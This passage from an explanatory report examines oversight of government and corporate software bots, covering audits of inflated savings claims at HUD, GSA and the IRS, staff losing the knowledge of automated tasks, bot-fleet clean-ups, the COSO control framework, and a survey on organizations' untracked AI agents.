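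HUD's records of who had access were no better. One employee who had received access to test a bot still had that access more than two years later, although HUD had abandoned the project. Another had kept access for almost a year without needing it. HUD's access list did not show that five users had permission to change files on a host machine. During a demonstration, one user opened an environment that was not assigned to them on the list.

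HUD OIG also found an attended bot that logged in to a database with a machine's credential instead of its user's. The database's records would therefore not readily show who had run a search, and the user might have seen information they had no right to see. HUD's guidelines prohibited this, but the bot was older than the guidelines and nobody had revised it.

Only two federal employees managed the program, and both had other duties and limited training in RPA. Contractors did most of the development and much of the daily support until March 2022, when HUD let their contract expire. Responsibility for the program moved from the chief financial officer to the chief information officer in December 2020, then to another office in April 2022 when the manager's post became vacant. HUD OIG found no evidence that anyone had updated a list of about 40 possible projects made before the first move,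 but it does not blame the moves for the faulty figures.

HUD was then considering letting individual offices build their own bots with limited central oversight. That might have eased the staff shortage, but the central team could not keep an accurate count of the 14 bots it was already responsible for.

HUD did not dispute the findings. Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023) reports that HUD gave no further details when asked how it would address the staffing problem. An undated HUD OIG summary lists all four of the OIG's recommendations as open, including those on logs, access and credentials.

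### GSA's 240,000 hours

GSA's claim was much larger. In its financial report for 2020, the agency stated that more than 70 bots were saving over 240,000 hours a year, which is about 3,400 hours per bot, or roughly two full-time jobs. In GSA's *State of Federal RPA Report* (2021), Gerard Badorrek put the government-wide total at around 1,000 bots and more than a million hours, or about 1,000 hours per bot. GSA may have automated unusually large tasks, but the difference was worth checking.

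GSA OIG found in November 2023 that the agency had not verified the hours it claimed with the people who used the bots, and called the claim "inaccurate and unreliable." GSA had also failed to track what its bots cost, so it could not tell whether they saved money. Since 2020, the community that GSA founded had been advising other agencies to track their total spending and average cost per bot.

HUD's evaluators found evidence for a much lower figure, while GSA's auditors found too little evidence for the figure the agency had published, so GSA's bots may still have saved a great deal of time.

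Other people had already relied on GSA's numbers. GSA's *State of Federal RPA* (2020) presented the agency's 70 bots and more than 200,000 hours as a model for the rest of the government. Even HUD OIG, in the evaluation that rejected HUD's figures, cited an estimate of 430,000 hours a year at GSA as an example of what agencies could achieve, though it noted in a footnote that it had not tested the figure.

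The auditors recommended that GSA track the cost of developing each bot and regularly evaluate the bots' performance, using measures an auditor could check. In June 2026 the GSA Office of Inspector General reviewed the agency's documents, met with its managers and did limited testing of the new procedures. It concluded that GSA had taken appropriate action and did not need to do more.

This is good evidence that an agency can fix how it measures savings, although the fix took up to two and a half years. The review gives no new total, so it doesn't confirm the old one. GSA took longer to resolve the 2024 security audit, probably because the chief financial officer's staff could measure savings largely on their own, while the owners of many different systems were responsible for the security plans.

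### A tax agency bot that staff could ignore

In May 2019, the IRS launched a bot that searched several websites to help staff decide whether a vendor was eligible for a government contract. The IRS expected it to save 11,250 hours a year. The bot worked, but many employees may not have used it.

TIGTA had better data than HUD's evaluators because it could compare a record of the bot's use with a list of contracts. It matched 1,096 of 2,774 new contracts to a use of the bot. At the IRS's estimate of 2.5 hours saved per contract, the bot saved 2,740 hours in its first year, or 24% of the expected amount.

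The estimate looks too high even if everyone had used the bot. Saving 11,250 hours would require 4,500 checks a year, but the IRS signed only 2,774 new contracts in the 13 months that TIGTA examined, and the bot could not process 60 of those. Using it for the other 2,714 would have saved 6,785 hours. The IRS may have meant to include checks on older contracts.

The IRS had offered training to all 224 of its contracting staff but left the bot optional, because managers preferred "a grass roots acceptance" and didn't want to hurt morale. This was a reasonable way to introduce a new tool, but the savings estimate should have allowed for people who kept doing the checks by hand.

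TIGTA's figure of 2,740 hours is uncertain too. For 826 contracts, it could not clearly match the bot's use to each contract, often because a vendor had more contracts than searches. If staff reused one search for several contracts, the bot saved more time than that. On the other hand, TIGTA checked how often staff used the bot, but it did not check the IRS's figure of 2.5 hours saved per use or test whether the bot was as accurate as a manual check.

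The cost figures were incomplete as well. The IRS paid the bot's contractor $376,450 from its general IT budget, so the expense did not appear in the RPA program's accounts. TIGTA valued the first year's savings at $328,800, which was less than the contractor's fee alone. It also estimated that fuller use could save another $2.4 million over five years. In its reply, reproduced in Tax Notes' *IRS Automation Projects Need Development, TIGTA Says* (2020), the IRS called this an opportunity to gain efficiency rather than a forgone cost saving. The distinction is fair, because freeing employees' time does not by itself reduce the payroll.

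In November 2018, RPA managers presented the IRS commissioner with their plans for governing the program. By July 2020 the program still had no approved charter, management plan or operating model, partly because the IRS had paused the work while it reviewed IT funding. It also lacked a suitable standard method for developing bots. But TIGTA found that staff had tested the contracting bot's key requirements before launch. As at GSA, checks before launch were stronger than oversight afterward.

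The IRS agreed to all four of TIGTA's recommendations and planned to complete them by September 30, 2021. It promised more training, a separate accounting code for each automation, a stronger governance structure and a development process designed for RPA.

The IRS's later records of AI projects had similar gaps. TIGTA (2025) found inconsistent reporting in the agency's AI inventory, which listed 68 projects in February 2024. In 2026 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the inventory omitted several tools and gave no information on how more than a quarter of the listed uses would benefit the agency.

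### Why unchecked savings weaken oversight

A program that seems to save a lot of time gives managers little reason to ask questions. At 1,600 working hours per employee per year, HUD claimed savings equivalent to more than eight employees, but its inspectors found savings equivalent to less than one. An official who had seen the lower figure would probably have asked which bots people were using.

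Nobody seems to have tested whether high reported savings reduce scrutiny. At GSA they helped prompt an audit, which GSA OIG planned partly to evaluate the 240,000-hour claim. But the audit appeared about three years after the period the claim covered, and an outside audit is a poor substitute for a manager who asks every few months whether a bot is still running.

The people best placed to check the savings also have little reason to check them. Checking takes time, and if the original estimate was too generous, correcting it lowers the number senior managers use to judge the program. The Federal RPA Community of Practice advised agencies that total hours saved should increase as a program matures. Retiring a bot reduces that total, even if the bot has not run for a year.

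This leaves a team without evidence for retiring bots it no longer needs. In the example above, the broken invoice bot still appears to save 1,000 hours in its third year, so removing it looks like a loss. If the team keeps it, the bot's account still has access to the finance system, and someone may spend time repairing the bot.

False savings can also make it harder to choose which bots to keep when money runs short. The HUD bot with the largest supported saving, 316 hours a year, reassigned employees' roles in an IT system. In HUD's figures it ranked far below the unused bot credited with 9,100 hours. Accurate costs might also have counted against the role-reassignment bot, since HUD OIG calculated that it would cost about $250 per hour saved over five years.

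## How staff forgot the work the bots had taken over

A company can correct an inflated savings estimate by timing a clerk doing the task by hand, but only if a clerk still knows how. Checking a bot's work takes the same knowledge, because only someone who knows what a correct entry looks like will notice a wrong one.

Process knowledge loss occurs when bots take over a task and staff no longer know how to do or correct it. It can undermine oversight even when the paperwork is in order. The invoice bot may have a current process owner and a custodian who opens the log every Friday, yet both may accept wrong entries because neither has ever entered an invoice.

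In June 2017, Forrester's *Operating Models Must Evolve To Address RPA Gaps* warned that once staff had programmed their knowledge into a bot and left, nobody would be able to "second-guess the machine." It compared a company in this position to a bakery that depends on a ready-made mix and has lost the original recipe. This was mostly a forecast, since Forrester estimated that only about 10% of the companies it had talked to were using RPA on a large scale. Eulerich and colleagues later identified the same problem in their interviews.

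RPA vendors had promised that bots would help organizations retain knowledge. UiPath's *Using RPA to Reduce Brain Drain* repeated a suggestion from a December 2014 conference that RPA could limit the damage when experienced employees leave, because it was a consistent way to gather and share what they knew. Bots can help retain knowledge even as staff forget the work, because they preserve some kinds of knowledge much better than others.

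### Three kinds of process knowledge

Ishadi Mirispelakotuwa, a doctoral researcher at Queensland University of Technology in Australia, has studied the problem with two supervisors. Their paper *Is RPA-Related Process Knowledge Loss Real?* (Mirispelakotuwa, Syed and Wynn, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of process knowledge. The examples and the last column below apply this distinction to the invoice bot.

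| Kind | What it covers | Example | What the bot preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | The order of the steps | Look up the order before comparing prices | Most of it, in the bot's workflow |
| Contextual | Circumstances that affect the work | One supplier's invoices wait at the end of the quarter because its discount is not yet settled | The rule, but seldom the reason |
| Experiential | Practical, hands-on skill | A clerk sees that a bill is ten times this supplier's usual amount | Very little |

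The bot that copied wrong exchange rates had a workflow that correctly recorded where on the website to find each rate. An employee who knew only the workflow could have confirmed that the bot was following its instructions, but one who had worked with exchange rates might have noticed that the figures were implausible.

### What RPA specialists noticed

The research program began with *Is RPA Causing Process Knowledge Loss?* (Mirispelakotuwa, Syed and Wynn, 2023), which drew on a review of 51 publications and interviews with seven RPA specialists in health care, education, insurance, consulting and local government. All seven worked on automation or process improvement, so they were mostly describing what they had seen other people forget.

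Developers discovered that business staff had forgotten the work when they went back to them with questions. One developer in education was told that "nobody in our team has done this task for the last two years." An automation architect in health care thought people tended to forget a process within six months to a year if they neither did it nor talked about it. This is one person's impression, but it is the study's only estimate of how quickly people forget.

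The specialists described several ways the knowledge could disappear. An expert might resign, or managers might move the whole team to other work because the bot had freed them from the task. Some employees kept what they knew to themselves because they feared for their jobs. Others became complacent, relying on the bot so heavily that they stopped paying attention. A project manager in insurance had seen people take less responsibility because they knew the bot was doing the job.

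Employees' knowledge could also become outdated even if they forgot nothing. When a new security rule required an extra identity check, for example, developers changed the bot, but staff who no longer did the task might not hear about the change and would know only the old process.

Mirispelakotuwa and her colleagues concluded that the division of tasks between people and bots had a particularly large effect. But they did not measure any of these effects, and nobody tested whether the staff could still do the work. The interviews show that specialists in several industries recognized the problem, and suggest plausible causes.

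### A clothing manufacturer and two unfinished cases

The 2024 study examined a single organization, a global clothing manufacturer, rather than specialists' opinions. Besides the three kinds of knowledge, it distinguished intentional from unintentional loss. It linked intentional loss to companies that combined RPA with business process management, the practice of mapping and redesigning how work gets done. This is probably because a company that maps a process before automating it can decide which parts its staff no longer need to know. The study linked the other factors, such as staff turnover, to unintentional loss.

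Mirispelakotuwa, in *Unveiling Dynamics Between Robotic Process Automation and Process Knowledge Loss*, summarized the program in 2025. The summary lists the ten factors in the initial model, which came from a broader review of the literature:

| Area | Factors |
|---|---|
| Employees | Turnover, hiding knowledge, resistance to learning, complacency, level of process expertise |
| Management | Support from top managers, moving staff to other work, IT outsourcing, RPA governance |
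| Design of the work | Division of tasks between people and bots |

Eight of these also appear among the ten factors in the 2023 paper, which adds outsourcing and resistance to learning. The clothing case then added others, including how a company breaks a process into segments. The summary does not identify who at the manufacturer noticed the loss, or when.

By 2025 Mirispelakotuwa was analyzing another case study and collecting data for one more. Early analysis suggested that the loss varied with how much of the work was automated and with the roles of people and bots. No results from the finished comparison seem to have appeared since.

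### KAS Bank's staff knew only their own steps

KAS Bank, a Dutch bank that administers investments for institutions, introduced RPA in 2016 to cut costs. *What Do You See in Your Bot?* (Oshri and Plugge, 2021) draws on 15 interviews at the bank. By the time of the interviews, five bots were working on 20 financial processes. Many employees had done this work in spreadsheets for more than a decade.

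Even before the bots took over the work, the operations staff did not know whole processes. The developers needed a description of each process from beginning to end to configure the bots, but the staff could describe only separate steps. This was because the work crossed several teams and departments, and each person had concentrated on entering data or solving problems in one part of it.

Mirispelakotuwa's summary cites KAS Bank as evidence that long use of RPA may cause employees to lose their understanding of the whole process. The case only partly supports this, because many of the bank's employees lacked that understanding before automation. Years of dividing the work among people had already caused the loss of understanding that researchers attribute to dividing it between people and bots. A company that surveys its staff only after automating could easily blame the bots for gaps in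 knowledge that existed before.

Bots made unclear handovers harder to resolve. Employees had previously known whom to ask, but they no longer knew who was responsible for what after bots took over most of the steps.

Exceptions also became harder to understand. In the bank's trial, 20% of transactions ended as exceptions. The bank wanted a bot to handle 2,000 transactions a week, which at that rate would have left staff 400 to repair. Previously, staff had judged the quality of the incoming data and filled in every field themselves. Now they had to correct the one faulty field listed in an exception report while seeing little of the data behind it. Some employees worked with the developers to prevent repeated exceptions. Others found the work discouraging and looked for different jobs, presumably taking their experience with them.

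Oshri and Plugge connect this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that people's contribution becomes more crucial as control systems advance. At KAS Bank, bots did the routine transactions, so staff got less practice with those but still had to handle the difficult ones. But Oshri and Plugge quote managers, designers, programmers and process experts, and did not test what the operations staff knew.

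### An accounting firm loses its software

The most detailed account of staff forgetting an automated task concerns specialized accounting software rather than an RPA bot. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes AccComp, a pseudonym for a Northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees. The firm kept the books for other companies, including records of fixed assets such as buildings, machinery and cars.

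These assets lose value over time, and the tax rules for recording this depreciation differ from the accounting rules. Accountants have to track the difference for years, and a mistake can be very hard to trace later. In 2008 AccComp bought software to track it. Accountants entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the software calculated the figures and produced a report laid out like the tax form. One experienced accountant recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all."

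The software was so reliable that the accountants gradually gave up three habits. They stopped following how it calculated its figures, although it had a function that explained them. They stopped keeping up with tax law, because the vendor updated the software whenever the law changed. They also stopped examining reports before submitting them, even though they were still legally responsible for them. One accountant answered the tax agency's questions by pasting in the software's suggested replies.

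Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a loop. Relying on the software made the accountants complacent, so they paid less attention and lost skill. Doing the task by hand then became harder, which gave them more reason to rely on the software. A similar loop affected the managers. The firm was performing well, so they saw no need to enforce training, and without training the accountants' skills declined further.

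AccComp's one precaution had been to appoint an accountant as the software's "key user," who attended outside courses and then taught the others. The firm encouraged the others to take outside training but did not require it, and it never assessed their skills. One of them recalled tuning out during the internal sessions.

In 2015 senior managers decided to replace the software with a single system for all accounting. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterward, and the team leader then began to realize how much the others had forgotten.

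Some months after the change, the tax agency and AccComp's clients started asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the accountants hadn't known the old software had been recording them. AccComp had to bring in the software vendor's consultants to trace the errors and correct the tax reports.

For seven years the results seemed perfect, and nobody noticed that staff had forgotten the work. The team leader realized it only when the software was gone, and outsiders found the resulting errors. Researchers discovered this by chance in November 2016, during interviews about automation in general, and first reported it in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018).

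Some of the affected accountants had forgotten the work, but two had joined the department at about the time the software arrived and had never learned the finer points of the work. The same would happen with any bot that runs for long enough. After five years, half of an accounts payable team might never have entered an ordinary invoice.

The study includes 25 interviews with 16 people, but only four of the 16 had lost skills themselves, and they described events from memory. Their accounts agreed with one another, and the errors in the balance sheets are strong evidence that the loss was real.

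It is less clear how far the case applies to bots. Tax depreciation requires judgment, whereas a clerk could probably relearn invoice entry in days. Bots also fail more often than AccComp's software did, which gives staff some practice. If the invoice bot returns 10% of invoices, the clerks still enter a few every day. But these are the unusual ones, so the clerks could become good at exceptions while forgetting what a normal invoice looks like.

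### Knowledge that survives and loss that companies choose

Losing a skill is harmless if nobody will need it again. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of drivers who no longer change gears by hand, and note that keeping up obsolete skills takes time from learning useful ones. They consider the loss a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand. By that standard, a company can let its clerks forget how to type invoices into the finance system, but somebody in accounts payable must still be able to recognize an incorrect invoice.

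Companies can also keep some of the knowledge in documentation. In the 2023 interviews, a project lead in insurance did not expect to lose process knowledge if experts left, because the team had already documented it. A consultant in local government also thought the loss was very small, but because the documentation was incomplete and people had to stay involved. Another insurance interviewee valued documentation but thought nothing was better than hands-on experience.

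AccComp's recovery shows that old records can help staff relearn work they have forgotten. The accountants could still open old client records in the discontinued software and extract spreadsheets from it, which they used to work out how it had calculated depreciation. This solved some fairly simple cases. For the rest, they needed the manual, the tax rules, colleagues in other departments and formal training.

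A bot's workflow could also help staff reconstruct a forgotten procedure, and is probably easier to read than ordinary program code. But it includes the bot's mistakes. If the developer misunderstood how to treat a discount, anyone who writes a procedure from the workflow will copy the mistake, and comparing the procedure with the bot won't reveal it.

### Remedies without a proper test

None of these studies tested a remedy by comparing staff who used it with similar staff who did not. Organizations did try several, with varying results:

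| Remedy | Who tried it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One trained expert who teaches the rest | AccComp, before 2015 | The others lost their skills, and then the expert left |
| Compulsory training, workshops and new manuals | AccComp, after the software was gone | Skills were clearly improving by mid-2017 |
| Process charts in offices, "process champions" and reviews every two months | KAS Bank | Interviewees found them helpful |
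| Written procedures | Several of the specialists' organizations | The specialists disagreed about how much knowledge they preserve |

AccComp's key-user arrangement is the closest thing to a failed trial, because it concentrated the knowledge in one person. The firm's later success is harder to interpret because it introduced several measures at once, while the accountants were doing the task by hand every day. That daily practice may have mattered more than the manuals.

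KAS Bank's champions trained colleagues and encouraged them to take responsibility for a whole process. The reviews covered how many tasks the bots had completed and why they had not completed others. Such reviews would not catch silent failures or show whether anyone could still do the work without the bot.

Procedures are easiest to write down before a bot goes live, while people still do the task. *Koordinaatio prosessiautomaatiohankkeissa* (Sirkiä, 2026), a Finnish master's thesis, proposes a form for assessing a process before it is automated and a specification document that business staff and developers share. At KAS Bank, such a document would at least have exposed the missing links between departments before anyone configured a bot. Somebody would still have to update it whenever the process changed.

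The most direct remedy is for staff to do the task by hand periodically, which gives them practice that documents can't. Nobody in these studies reports having tried this. For the invoice bot, a manual run of 40 invoices at six minutes each would take four hours. A run every three months would take 16 hours a year, less than 2% of the 876 net hours the bot saved in its first year. The clerks should work from the original invoices without seeing the bot's entries, then compare the two. The comparison would also catch some silent failures, and the run would give a current figure for how long the task takes.

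The health care architect estimated that staff forget the work in six months to a year. A manual run every three months would give them practice before then, but the estimate is too weak to base a schedule on. More complicated tasks might need more frequent practice, and a batch of 40 might never include the rare exceptions.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues leave ways of managing skill loss to future research, and Mirispelakotuwa's question about how organizations can reduce it is still open. A company that uses the same bot in several offices could test whether regular practice helps. Clerks in half the offices would do the bot's work by hand every three months, while the others would rely on written procedures. At the start and again after a year, researchers would give all the clerks a batch of finished entries containing deliberate errors and count how many errors they found.

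## How organizations cleaned up their bot fleets

A company whose clerks have forgotten how to enter invoices can't easily retire its invoice bot, even if the bot costs more than it saves. So a clean-up has to consider which tasks staff can still do themselves.

To clean up its bots, a company first finds them and matches each one to an owner and a purpose. It then keeps, merges, rebuilds or retires each bot, and removes any access that nobody needs. No organization seems to have published a record of every step, so the evidence for each step comes from different sources.

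### What prompted clean-ups

A bot can become too expensive even if it works well. In WatersTechnology's *Nordea*, Agnieszka Belowska-Goslawska, head of the bank's robotics center, warned that indirect license costs could outweigh the efficiencies bots bring. Vendors of the applications that bots use had begun to treat "digital employees" as a separate category from human users.

These charges come on top of the fee for the RPA platform. Suppose a small bot saves 100 hours a year, worth $3,000 at $30 an hour, and logs in to three applications. If each vendor charged $1,000 a year for the bot's account, the bot would save nothing. A bot that saved 1,000 hours would still be well worth having, so the charges matter most for the small, easy automations that departments tend to build. Departments could also try to avoid the charges by running bots under an employee's login, which would make the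 bots harder to find.

Nordea was looking for ways to reduce these costs, though the warning isn't evidence that it retired any bots.

RPA platform fees also led companies to reconsider. An automation leader at a financial services firm, quoted in Forrester's *TEI of Power Automate RPA Spotlight*, said the licensing costs of its previous tool "didn't really make sense." The study promotes Microsoft's competing product, so it was likely to feature dissatisfied customers of other vendors. HFS Research, an analyst firm, estimated that up to 60% of purchased licenses went unused. An organization can cancel unused licenses without affecting working bots, or it can share them. Washington State's technology agency, WaTech, planned to share them among the agencies it serves, according to its *Enterprise automation action plan* (2025).

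Switching to another RPA vendor gives a company a reason to examine every bot, because it has to move each one or leave it behind. But Gartner's *3 Critical Steps When Planning an RPA Migration* (2024) reports that organizations often focus on moving their automations without considering the long-term benefits of improving the processes. They then pay to rebuild bots they might have dropped after a closer look.

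Deutsche Telekom had seven RPA platforms, according to the blog post *The RPA journey from Deutsche Telekom*. One change to its main customer management system led to change requests on four of the platforms and affected many bots. Some bots had more than 220 steps.

Audits prompted the cleanups at HUD and GSA, where inspectors found problems that the programs' managers had missed or left uncorrected. Other organizations gave up on RPA altogether. *Failing Upward* (Deichler, 2018) describes a bank that told a payments conference it had tried RPA and eventually had to abandon it.

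### Finding the bots and their owners

Blueprint, which helps companies move bots between platforms, sells a review of a customer's whole fleet. According to its *Automated Estate Assessment*, the review shows how many automations there are, what each one does, when it last ran and which applications it uses. Blueprint charges at least $25,000 and promises results in a week, compared with about four months for a manual review of a sample.

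The customer sends Blueprint the files to analyze. This should work well for bots on platforms the customer knows about, but it will miss bots whose files nobody thought to send. To find those, the customer can compare its bot register with the scheduler's records and the login records of the systems that bots use.

| What the company finds | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A registered bot with no recent runs | An office abandoned it, or it runs only once a year | Ask the process owner |
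| A scheduled bot missing from the register | A department built it without telling the central team | Find the builder and register it |
| A bot account that no bot uses | Someone retired the bot but left the account | Disable the account |
| A clerk's login that enters invoices faster than anyone can type | An attended bot is using the clerk's login | Ask the clerk |

A company can start looking for a bot's owner with the name in the register, but that person has to confirm that the bot still serves a purpose and agree to take responsibility for it. If nobody claims the bot, the company can pause it and wait for complaints before deleting anything. A bot that runs every quarter might need a pause of three months or more. The company also needs someone who can do the bot's work by hand if a complaint comes in.

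### Deciding which bots to keep

A manager at an unnamed oil and gas technology provider told Blueprint that the company had retired 31 of its 100 automations while moving to Microsoft Power Automate. The move took three months instead of the two years the company had first estimated, and the total cost of ownership fell by 40%.

If every bot had cost the same, retiring 31 would have cut the cost by 31%, and the rest of the saving would have come from running the other 69 more cheaply. This is plausible because the company changed platforms at the same time. But the account is an undated testimonial on the website of the firm that sold the service, so it may describe an unusually successful project.

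Less is known about the outcome of a more recent case at Markerstudy, a British insurance group. Hitachi Digital Services' *The successor to RPA* describes an assessment that found 457 automations there, some of them stopgaps for problems in other systems. They ran on platforms including Automation Anywhere, Blue Prism, Kofax, Nintex and UiPath. The findings led to a plan to consolidate, but the company's contracts ran from September 2025 to April 2028, so moving bots off a platform early might save little until its contract ended.

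Markerstudy also had a CoE, which coached teams to build and maintain their own bots with Nintex's software, according to an undated customer story, *Markerstudy Group achieves 15 FTE time savings*. Such a center could know its Nintex bots well but know little about what people were running on the other platforms.

Hitachi Digital Services sells AI agents as a replacement for RPA, so it had a reason to emphasize the disorder. Still, 457 is a specific count from a named customer, which makes it good evidence that the customer had a large fleet to sort out. Neither Markerstudy nor the oil and gas provider seems to have published a count from a year or more later.

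Merging bots can mean fewer accounts and less repair work. But a company should not merge its invoice bot with one that pays suppliers, because no single account should do both jobs.

### Removing access and data

Retiring a bot in the RPA platform is usually easy. ServiceNow's *Retire a robot in RPA Hub* (2025) tells administrators to check first that the bot isn't assigned to any process or pool of bots. Nobody can use a retired bot again. If the bot was attended, the software also removes its user from the bot's associated processes.

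These steps happen in the RPA platform. Someone still has to close the invoice bot's account in the finance system and remove its custodian's and developers' access, which GSA often left in place.

A retired bot may leave data behind too. The Swedish city of Helsingborg (2025) deletes everything an RPA process has stored once the process ends. This protects people's privacy, but an organization that does the same should first save any logs its auditors might need. Otherwise it might be unable to trace a wrong entry discovered after the bot is gone.

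### Giving work back to people

Re-manualization means returning an automated task to people. Artur Modliński of the University of Lodz and colleagues in Finland and Spain introduced the term because they found no earlier description of the practice. They did qualitative research among managers whose companies used RPA and presented the results at a conference in Münster in 2022, according to Science in Poland's *Scientists investigate trend of people taking over jobs of robots*.

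All the managers considered RPA efficient, but they gave many reasons for taking work away from bots. Some had introduced bots with too much enthusiasm and too little understanding of what the bots could do. Others had failed to prepare their teams, which usually left employees dissatisfied. New laws or changes in a company's own processes made some bots unsuitable. Other bots had programming errors, or couldn't be updated because the company lacked the experts or money.

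In some companies, employees "stole" tasks back from bots that were doing them correctly. This case is the most troublesome for oversight because no manager decided on the change. The register could still list the bot as active, and the company could keep counting the bot's savings, while a clerk did the work.

Modliński and colleagues described re-manualization as rare, but interviews, though useful for learning why managers do something, are a poor measure of how often they do it. The managers might also have missed any cases where employees quietly took tasks back.

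Science in Poland gives no figure for how much staff time the return to manual work took. For the invoice bot, it would be the 876 net hours that the bot saved in its first year, more than half a full-time job, plus the time to retrain any clerks who had forgotten the task.

Doing a small bot's work by hand can be the better choice. The HUD bot that emailed a survey was expected to save only 24 hours a year. If it also needed 24 hours of attention a year, going back to manual work would take no extra staff time, and the department would have one less account to look after.

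### Replacing bots with APIs

If a task is worth automating but the bot keeps breaking, a company can connect the systems directly through an API. In 2023, researchers interviewed 11 experts from various industries about how to make this change, then tested their proposed design in interviews with two more. The researchers arrived at four steps.

First, the company identifies small tasks that each involve only one system. The invoice bot reads a mailbox and types into the finance system, so its work would become at least two tasks. Next, developers write a separate workflow program that sets the order of the tasks. This program must work the same way whether a bot or an API does each task.

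In the third step, developers build and test bots that several processes can use. Each bot should be able to repeat a task without causing harm. The invoice bot already has one such protection, because it enters an invoice only if its number is new.

Finally, the company monitors the bots and decides which ones to replace with APIs. Developers match each bot's data fields to the API's, which may have different names or formats. The workflow program then sends the task to the API instead of the bot.

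The researchers proposed 11 criteria for choosing which bots to replace first. A company rates each bot from 1 to 4 on every criterion and decides how much weight each criterion should have:

Priority = sum of (weight × rating)

Suppose a company weights how often screens change at 3, the number of cases at 2 and the importance of the work at 1. With ratings of 4, 3 and 3, the invoice bot scores 12 + 6 + 3 = 21. A bot that prepares an important annual report might have ratings of 1, 1 and 4, for a score of 9. The company would replace the invoice bot first.

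Other criteria include speed, errors, legal constraints and whether the system will soon be retired. Bots that work across several systems get a lower priority, because RPA is most useful for those jobs.

The researchers built a prototype for a telecommunications company's process for checking customers' lines. One bot looked up a location number and another checked which internet connections were available there. The prototype demonstrated the method, but nobody tested it in live use. The method works best for bots that developers designed with replacement in mind. A bot with 220 steps, like some at Deutsche Telekom, would need extensive redesign first.

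None of the 11 criteria concerns whether the bot has an owner or whether anyone still needs its work. A company that skipped the earlier stages of a clean-up could therefore replace an orphaned bot with an orphaned API connection. The connection would also need credentials, and it could run unnoticed for longer than the bot because changes to the screen wouldn't break it.

*Integrating Business Process Management and APIs into an Existing RPA Environment* (Figueiredo, 2025) examined a large bank that added APIs and workflow software to its existing bots. Interviews, internal documents and system data indicated that the bank's processes became more resilient and easier to monitor, although the extra software initially made them more technically complex. Figueiredo also warned of "orchestration sprawl," in which workflow programs multiply without enough governance and become as fragmented as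 the bots once were. The evidence comes from one bank, but the warning is reasonable because people can neglect workflow programs as easily as bots.

### The COSO framework

*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024) sets out 14 requirements for governing bots. They cover access, changes to bots, IT operations, and decisions about when to use bots. Eulerich, Gruene and Wood wrote the paper for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a US body whose internal-control standard most auditors use.

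Eight of the requirements correspond to one of the five oversight tasks:

| Oversight task | COSO requirements | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Know which bots exist | Keep an accurate inventory of unattended bots; identify bots that affect internal controls | Attended bots |
| Name someone responsible | None specifically | Confirming that the named person still has the role |
| Monitor the bots | Monitor their servers; manage incidents; log departures from the schedule | Wrong entries made on schedule |
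| Control changes | Restrict access to the bots' code; have a formal change process; limit who can put changes into live use | Changes to other software the bots use |
| Retire bots and revoke access | None | The whole task |

The other six cover whether existing software could do the job, whether an existing bot could do it, compliance with IT standards, developers' competence, passwords and security, and backups. The first two are also useful in a clean-up. HUD might have avoided at least one expensive bot by checking whether mail merge could do the job.

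The inventory requirement leaves out attended bots, which are easy for departments to build on their own and hard to tell apart from the employees whose logins they use. The document's appendix has a broader checklist that includes an up-to-date inventory of all bots. A company that followed only the 14 requirements could list fewer bots than one that used the checklist.

The detailed advice fills some of the other gaps. Eulerich and colleagues recommend recording each bot's assigned responsibilities in the inventory, testing relevant bots regularly and assessing the risks of software updates. They recommend reviewing whether each automation is worth its cost, but for bots with poor returns they suggest only that companies "re-evaluate" or adjust them. The checklist includes regular reviews of access permissions but doesn't mention retired bots, so a company that met all 14 requirements could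 easily still have GSA's problem with leftover access.

The document's most useful advice for a company that has just finished a clean-up is to compare its inventory regularly with the bots actually deployed, so that it can find new bots that nobody registered. The document gives no schedule for this comparison, so a busy team can postpone it.

The requirements come from earlier research by Eulerich, Wood and colleagues, who asked professionals at various organizations for feedback. That feedback is reasonable evidence that the controls are sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether companies that adopt them keep better track of their bots.

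### Whether oversight lasted

Most organizations probably finished their clean-up with an accurate register of bots but no reliable way to keep it accurate. The published cases describe how organizations counted bots, retired them and moved them to new platforms, but rarely what people did afterward. If nobody updated the register, the staff turnover assumed earlier would leave about 27 of the oil and gas provider's 69 remaining bots with at least one outdated name within a year.

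Some changes look more lasting. The Swedish universities assigned people to monitor bots when they set up their center, and the GSA Office of Inspector General accepted the agency's new way of measuring savings. But GSA still had not finished its work on monitoring by March 2026, and Washington State's 2025 plan still listed tools for tracking bot usage as a goal.

A clean-up can give staff enough time for oversight, at least for a while. In the earlier example, three people looked after 100 bots. Oversight needed 1,800 hours a year, but they had only 800 left after working on repairs and new bots. Suppose they retired 31 bots, spending ten hours on each.

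| Year after the clean-up | Bots | Hours left for oversight | Hours oversight needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 1,234 | 1,242 |
| 2 | 89 | 1,064 | 1,602 |
| 3 | 109 | 584 | 1,962 |

In the first year, the team would have almost exactly enough time. By the second, the 20 bots it had added would leave it more than 500 hours short, and by the third it would be worse off than before the clean-up. If it retired one old bot for every new one, the same three people could keep overseeing all 69 bots.

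## What surveys show about who tracks and owns AI agents

A company that has cleaned up its bots may have to do much the same for its AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses its own steps toward a goal and carries them out with software tools. An agent doing the invoice bot's job might read an unfamiliar invoice and decide where to look up the order. Someone still has to know that the agent exists and be responsible for what it does.

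Most of the evidence on whether anyone tracks and owns organizations' AI agents comes from surveys paid for by companies that sell agent security. Based on these surveys, many organizations probably have incomplete lists of their agents, but it is unclear how incomplete the lists are.

### Unknown agents

In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit association for the security industry, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into agents, while 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once.

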